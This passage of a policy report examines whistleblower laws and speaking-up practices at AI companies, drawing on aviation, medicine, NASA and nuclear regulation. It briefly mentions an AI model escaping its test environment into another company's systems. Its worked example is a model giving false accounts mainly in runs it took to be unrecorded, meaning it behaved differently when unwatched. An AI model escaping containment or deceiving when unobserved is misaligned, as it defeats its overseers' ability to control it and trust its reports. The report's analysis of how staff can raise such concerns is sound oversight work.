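The law does make retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule would have helped the executive OpenAI fired, but a concern about children's safety probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes it a "large" developer, though an employee can also sue for damages.

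A protected report may still achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Lochridge had a similar problem, because the agency he complained to handled complaints of retaliation against employees, not submersible safety.

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

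AI staff in New York may nevertheless have better protection than those in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is unusually broad. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025), the law protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, the worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow time to fix the problem. The researcher would already have done this. The law also waives the requirement when a danger is imminent and serious, or when the supervisor knows about it and won't act.

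People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can report the provider and answer follow-up questions anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Confidentiality was their main safeguard in the tool's first months. The EU's legal protection against retaliation would extend to reports of AI Act breaches from August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

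Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those the act lists by use, from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a company that ignores these obligations is not breaching them, so its employees have no such breach to report.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to health, safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August.

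Their example is the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Under the bill, an employee who had foreseen this could have warned the government by describing a substantial and specific danger. Under SB 53, the same employee would have needed reason to think the danger could hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

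Congress could also take protection away. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws. If it overrode SB 53's whistleblower provisions, Californians would depend on whatever the federal law put in their place.

### What the companies promise

SB 53 sets a minimum for reporting inside large developers. They must let covered employees report a catastrophic danger anonymously, tell them each month what the investigation has found or done, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A report need not go to an officer or director accused in it. An employee may use the channel in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore follow the company's procedure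 correctly and still have no claim if a manager identified and punished her.

Beyond that minimum, the companies differ in whether they have anyone independent to hear a concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive dedicated to risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a similar role, and the other eight scored zero on this measure. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written policies, so they may not reflect how well a company handles concerns in practice.

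The wording of these policies also affects what staff can safely report. Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks the law, and any employee, even outside the safety team, may report that to the government. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An employee can report a broken promise to pause, but if the company promised only to consider a pause, she would have to show that it never considered one.

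## What training and workplace culture make people speak up?

A legal right to report doesn't help an engineer who hasn't noticed a danger or thinks it is somebody else's problem. College classes may help with both problems, although most of the evidence comes from what engineers remember years later. Workshops on speaking up have had mixed results. The strongest evidence is that staff are more likely to report misconduct when both their supervisor and their co-workers behave ethically.

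Measures that only make reporting easier can do limited good, because they don't help when an engineer has nothing she feels she ought to report. In the invented example, the engineer with a weaker professional identity had a 15% chance of noticing a danger, judging it serious and feeling responsible for it. If her employer made reporting so easy that she always reported and persisted, the chance of a persistent warning would rise from 4.5% to 15%.

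### Training that engineers remember

Cech and Finelli asked 120 engineers to imagine discovering that their boss had falsified data during the design of a phone camera. Depending on the version they read, the data concerned toxic materials, performance on different skin tones, compliance with disability law or sexual harassment in the division. Engineers who remembered learning about ethical responsibilities as undergraduates were less inclined to call the problem irrelevant to their work, answering a full point lower than the others on a five-point scale. But when asked whether reporting it would be outside their comfort zone, they differed from the others by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance.

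Engineers who remembered learning to be mindful of public welfare were 0.47 points less uncomfortable about reporting. Only about 23 people remembered such training, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the survey, training was more clearly linked to feeling responsible than to being ready to report. Engineers were also less comfortable reporting false data about disability access or harassment than false data about toxic materials, perhaps because physical hazards seem more like part of an engineer's job.

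Cech and Finelli's 2024 paper, *Learning to prioritize the public good*, has a better sample, which represents practicing engineers across the United States. Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, say it included over 500 engineers. Those who had received ethics and public welfare training in school were 30% more likely than the others to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action.

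These percentages are relative, so if 25 of every 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, about 33 of every 100 trained ones would have. People can't act on a problem they haven't noticed, so much of the difference in action may come from the difference in noticing. If both figures compare all trained engineers with all untrained ones, then trained engineers who had noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act on it (1.52 divided by 1.30).

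The survey can't show that the classes caused either difference. A student who already cares about public safety is more likely to choose an ethics class, to remember it ten years later and to look for problems at work. An engineer who once reported something may also try harder to remember where she learned to do it. And training may lead people to call more things ethical issues without helping them notice more dangers.

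Cech and Finelli can reply that training at work or through professional societies had comparatively little connection with what engineers noticed or did. If conscientious people simply remembered all their training better, workplace training should have shown the same pattern as classes, so faulty memory is a less likely explanation. This doesn't rule out self-selection, because students often choose their ethics classes, while employers can make everyone attend a course.

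Cech's explanation in *Educating People-First Engineers* (University of Michigan College of Engineering, 2024) is that students take public welfare more seriously when it comes up in courses for their major, while companies have little reason to offer training that makes staff question the company's work. Finelli has tried raising such issues in a circuits class, teaching about conflict minerals alongside capacitors. Some students were very interested, and others told her that the class was not the place for it.

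Few courses teach engineers what to do after they recognize a problem. *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes one that does. Over seven weeks, students wrote an opinion article about a danger in their field, studied legal protections and planned how they would blow the whistle in several invented cases. Afterward they worried more about technology's effects on privacy and security, and some wrote that they felt more responsible for harmful technologies.

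Only 16 students took the course, all by choice, and there was no comparison group. Cech and Finelli suspect these students already cared more than most, so a required course might change people more. It might also meet the resistance Finelli met in her circuits class. A university could test whether such a course leads to more warnings by assigning students to it at random and asking them several years later about specific incidents at work.

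### Codes and oaths

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to decide 11 difficult cases. About half read a short version of the ACM's code of ethics and could open the full text. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly in any of the 11 cases.

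Both groups were reminded to behave ethically, so this is evidence that the code adds little to a general reminder. It is weaker evidence that the code adds nothing. In the case about a responsibility to report, 74% of people who had seen the code chose one of the two options, compared with 62% of those who had not, and the study was too small to reliably distinguish that gap from chance.

The developers could skim their code of ethics, whereas Burt's internal auditors, who became stricter, had to confirm that they followed theirs. A company that wants its code to affect a decision should probably make people apply a specific rule from it to that decision.

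Another of the 11 cases resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during government tests. Of the 63 students, 19 mentioned the scandal afterward. None of those 19 had agreed to build the software in the case, compared with 12 of the other 44. Of the 105 professionals, only one mentioned the scandal, and 42 agreed to build the software.

McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their decisions to well-known disasters. Students who follow the news may be more careful for other reasons, so stories about disasters might not affect everyone the same way. These stories are also most useful when a new danger resembles an earlier one. Volkswagen's engineers recognized the problem and objected to management, but they didn't take it to the authorities.

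*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who then played a game in which they could make money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

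The experiment was large, so its results are fairly trustworthy, but they concern people's own honesty in the minutes after a promise. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* mentions longer-lasting promises, such as the Dutch Banker's Oath, and describes the earlier evidence on oaths as mixed. An engineer who takes an oath at graduation may not think of it during a release review 15 years later.

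A company could instead require each researcher to sign a statement at the review itself that she has told the reviewers about every result that worried her. She would then have to lie to stay quiet. The statement would not help with results she had already dismissed.

### Practicing the difficult conversation

Other training has people practice speaking up. Its best-known method is the two-challenge rule, which IHI's *Video Transcript* traces to army aviation. A crew member who sees someone do something unsafe points it out, and does so again if the person doesn't respond. If there is still no response, the crew member may take over that person's duties.

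AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from a US health agency, describes the hospital version, in which someone whose second challenge fails goes to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command. The rule makes repeating an objection part of the job, so it looks less like stubbornness. But a researcher at an AI company usually can't stop a release the way a copilot can take the controls.

Training people to speak up is harder than telling them they should. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomized trial of 71 practicing anesthesiologists in Boston. Thirty-five attended a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation, and 36 attended it afterward. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. The workshop made no significant difference in any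 of the three situations.

The trial was small. If the workshop had raised the share of people who spoke up from 25% to 45%, a study of this size would have missed the effect about half the time. Even so, the result is discouraging, because the participants had just practiced and no real patient or job was at risk. Participants often said they held back because they were unsure about the problem or respected the other person's experience. Knowing the other person made it harder for some to speak up and easier for others. Getting a second opinion also helped, and a company can make that easier without a workshop.

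*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) compares this trial with an earlier one in which Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anesthesia trainees the two-challenge rule and found an improvement. Pian-Smith's team had told them to expect chances to practice speaking up, and still thought the trainees' scores were low. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainees who had learned specific ways to question a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had learned general teamwork. Specific training may work better than general advice, and better on trainees than on specialists with settled habits.

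O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve speaking up in health care and found mixed results. In one of the more successful attempts, nurses watched videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up, and then made plans for doing it. Their scores improved, while those of a comparison group did not. Overall, the reviewers concluded that education alone may not change deeply rooted habits.

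### Supervisors and co-workers

Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013), in *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*, studied whether ethical supervisors alone affect whether employees report misconduct, or whether they need support from ethical co-workers. In their largest study, 6,554 employees of 16 manufacturing and technology firms had seen someone break their company's ethical standards in the past year, and about half had reported it.

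The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* found that 65% of employees who knew of misconduct reported it if they rated both their supervisor and their co-workers as highly ethical, compared with 40% if they gave either a low rating. These were real reports, but the same employees gave the ratings after the event. An employee whose report led to a good response would probably think better of her supervisor, so some of the high ratings may be a result of reporting rather than a cause of it.

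Mayer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they told 116 people that they were working online with a team that could win $300. The researchers secretly played all the other members. The team's leader sent a message that stressed either following the rules or winning. Later, one member admitted looking up the answer on his phone, which the rules forbade, and three others either objected or congratulated him. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether any issues had come up and counted how many mentioned the cheating.

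Overall, an ethical leader made no significant difference to whether participants reported the cheating. When the co-workers objected to the cheating, an ethical leader roughly tripled the odds of reporting, but the study was small, so the true effect could be much smaller. The leader's message had no clear effect when the co-workers approved of the cheating.

Fear of retaliation helped explain these results, but doubts about whether a report would achieve anything did not. An employee who trusts her boss may still worry that her colleagues will call her a snitch. At an AI company, a chief executive who invites criticism may therefore have little effect on a team whose members roll their eyes at it.

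Having a kind boss isn't enough either. Mayer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, in which people with supportive supervisors were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing but slightly less likely to have reported it. They may have wanted to protect a boss they liked. Researchers who like their manager might likewise hesitate to write something that could delay her product.

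Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, defined psychological safety in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of health care trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, trainees who described their workplace as encouraging were more likely to speak up. Even so, more than a third of the 771 with clinical experience had kept quiet in a risky situation.

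Short, scheduled conversations may help people speak up. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, hospitals introduced structured briefings during operations. Scrub technicians, anesthesia staff and circulating staff then found it easier to speak up, while surgical residents, who already found it easy, did not change. The study compared periods before and after the briefings were introduced, so something else may have caused the improvement. Anesthesia and circulating staff found it harder to speak up in more difficult operations, when a warning might be most valuable.

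Psychological safety mainly affects whether people report what already worries them, so a friendly, open team can still be completely wrong about a danger. It is also hard to measure progress by counting reports. In Edmondson's early hospital research, better-led nursing units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss them.

### Someone to call

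Sometimes people speak up clearly and still fail to prevent harm. Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, describe a patient at an American hospital whose heart tracing showed that a particular drug would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists emphatically warned the cardiologist, but he insisted on the drug, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. The hospital's reviewers concluded that the nurses had lacked a precise way to escalate their objection at that moment.

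The hospital responded with an ordered list of people to call and their phone numbers. When Sur and colleagues later surveyed nursing staff, 89 of the 128 respondents had at some point feared that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient. Forty-eight of those 89 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that person and their own supervisor. Long-serving staff had the same problem as newcomers.

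About a quarter of respondents had used the new list and 79% said they would use it, but 47% were unsure how. One reason may be that the copies on the walls didn't include the phone numbers. Only supervisors carried those, so a nurse who disagreed with her supervisor might have had to ask that supervisor for the number.

Only about 9% of staff answered the survey, and Sur and colleagues did not measure whether the list prevented any harm. The result still suggests a simple test. An AI company could ask 20 employees whom they would contact if their manager dismissed a danger. If they gave 12 different answers, the company would have a problem that encouraging people to speak up would not fix.

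Official channels can also replace conversations that need to happen immediately. In *South Korean Nurses’ Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety*, nurses relied mainly on the official reporting system instead of challenging colleagues directly. A report filed after an operation can help protect future patients, but it comes too late to prevent harm during that operation.

### Reporting and dissent in dangerous industries

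In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own near misses.

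Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. For AI companies, the main benefit of such reports is that staff at one company could learn from another's near miss. For example, Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI disclosed one.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, because a description of an unusual test may identify the few people who could have run it. The incentive to report also differs, because a pilot who reports her own mistake gets protection from its consequences, while an AI researcher would usually be reporting something her employer's model did.

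After the Columbia accident, investigators told NASA to give control of technical requirements and any exceptions to them to engineers who had no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave engineers this authority and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. The change addresses a weakness from the Challenger years, when the people who could waive a safety requirement also had a launch date to meet.

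The new arrangement was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch, and Discovery returned safely. The two officials had recorded their dissent but had not appealed, because they thought the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

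That was a clear improvement on 1986, when Thiokol's objections never reached the launch director. But an independent voice guarantees little. Griffin could still accept the risk, and the safe return doesn't prove he was right.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for staff who disagree with one of its technical positions. An employee submits a differing professional opinion in writing, a panel that had no part in the original decision reviews it, and a senior manager must answer. The employee can appeal. In 2013, inspector Michael Peck used the process to argue that the Diablo Canyon plant in California should stop running until its owner showed that the plant could withstand stronger shaking from nearby faults. The commission rejected his argument the following year but had to give its reasons.

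Peck only had to argue that nobody had properly shown the plant would survive an earthquake, not prove that one would wreck it.

The process has not removed the fear of speaking up. In a 2018 internal study, some employees who had raised differing views said they had suffered for it at work. People who lose an argument may be quick to see a poor appraisal as punishment. Their colleagues will hear about it whether or not they are right, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

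### One ambiguous result, two processes

The case of the researcher whose model gave false accounts in 6 of 200 runs can show what a process like this might change. Suppose 100 of the runs appeared to the model to be unrecorded, and all six false accounts came from those. If recording made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 70. But she had looked for a dozen such patterns, and the probability that at least one would look this striking by chance is about one in six.

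In an ordinary process, she posts the result in her team's chat. One colleague says the test probably confuses the model. Her manager asks her to keep an eye on it. She means to run more tests but has other work to finish before the release in three weeks. Nobody has rejected her concern, so she has no decision to appeal, and raising it again without new data would feel like nagging. Nobody mentions the result at the release review.

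The alternative is a proposal, not a tested design. It has three rules:

- A named reviewer outside the product team receives the concern.
- The reviewer must reply in writing within five working days, and the release waits if the reply is late.
- If the researcher still disagrees, the person who approves the release must read and sign her dissent, in her own words.

She writes half a page on what she saw, why it might matter and which test would change her mind. The reviewer asks for 1,000 new runs, half of them apparently unrecorded. If the original pattern is real and just as common in the new runs, the apparently unrecorded half should produce about 30 false accounts. It produces 11, and the other half produces five. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in that direction, about one time in ten.

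The reviewer now thinks the pattern is probably a quirk and recommends releasing the model with extra monitoring. The researcher thinks 16 unexplained lies are a problem whether or not the model knows who is watching. She writes this in her dissent and predicts what the monitors will find if she is right. The executive reads the dissent and approves the release.

In both versions, the company releases the model. Under the proposed process, though, it has replaced a guess with a measurement, the person responsible knows about the disagreement, and someone can check the prediction later. The researcher also doesn't need unusual courage to raise the matter a second time, because there are rules for doing so.

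The proposal has drawbacks. If staff send 40 concerns a month and each takes five hours to review, the reviewer has more than a full-time job, and may start dismissing concerns as carelessly as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some of their monitors' warnings. An executive might treat a signed dissent as permission to go ahead. A researcher who signs three dissents in a year may find that nobody wants her on a project. A company could test the process by introducing it in half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many problems each half found before release. It should also compare how often dissenters and other staff are later promoted.

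### How the measures compare

| Measure | Steps it may improve | Evidence | Fit with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare training in college | Noticing, taking responsibility | Good sample, but remembered training and self-selected students | Slow, and misses researchers from other fields |
| Code of ethics | Taking responsibility | No clear effect in one modest experiment | Easy to adopt, but probably weak unless tied to a decision |
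| Honesty oath | Reporting | Large experiment on people's own tax honesty | Could come just before a release review |
| Speaking-up workshop | Reporting, persisting | Mixed, with no effect in a small randomized trial | Most promising for new staff |
| Ethical supervisors and co-workers | Reporting | Thousands of real cases and a small experiment, all about clear misconduct | Good, but hard to create by decree |
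| Named contacts | Persisting | One hospital survey with few responses | Cheap and quick to set up |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Noticing, reporting | Decades of use in aviation, without a controlled test | Needs a neutral host and careful protection of identities |
| Independent technical authority | Judging seriousness, persisting | A few cases at NASA | Needs reviewers with no stake in the release date |
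| Formal dissent process | Persisting | Long use in nuclear regulation, with some complaints of reprisal | Suits ambiguous results if dissenters' careers don't suffer |
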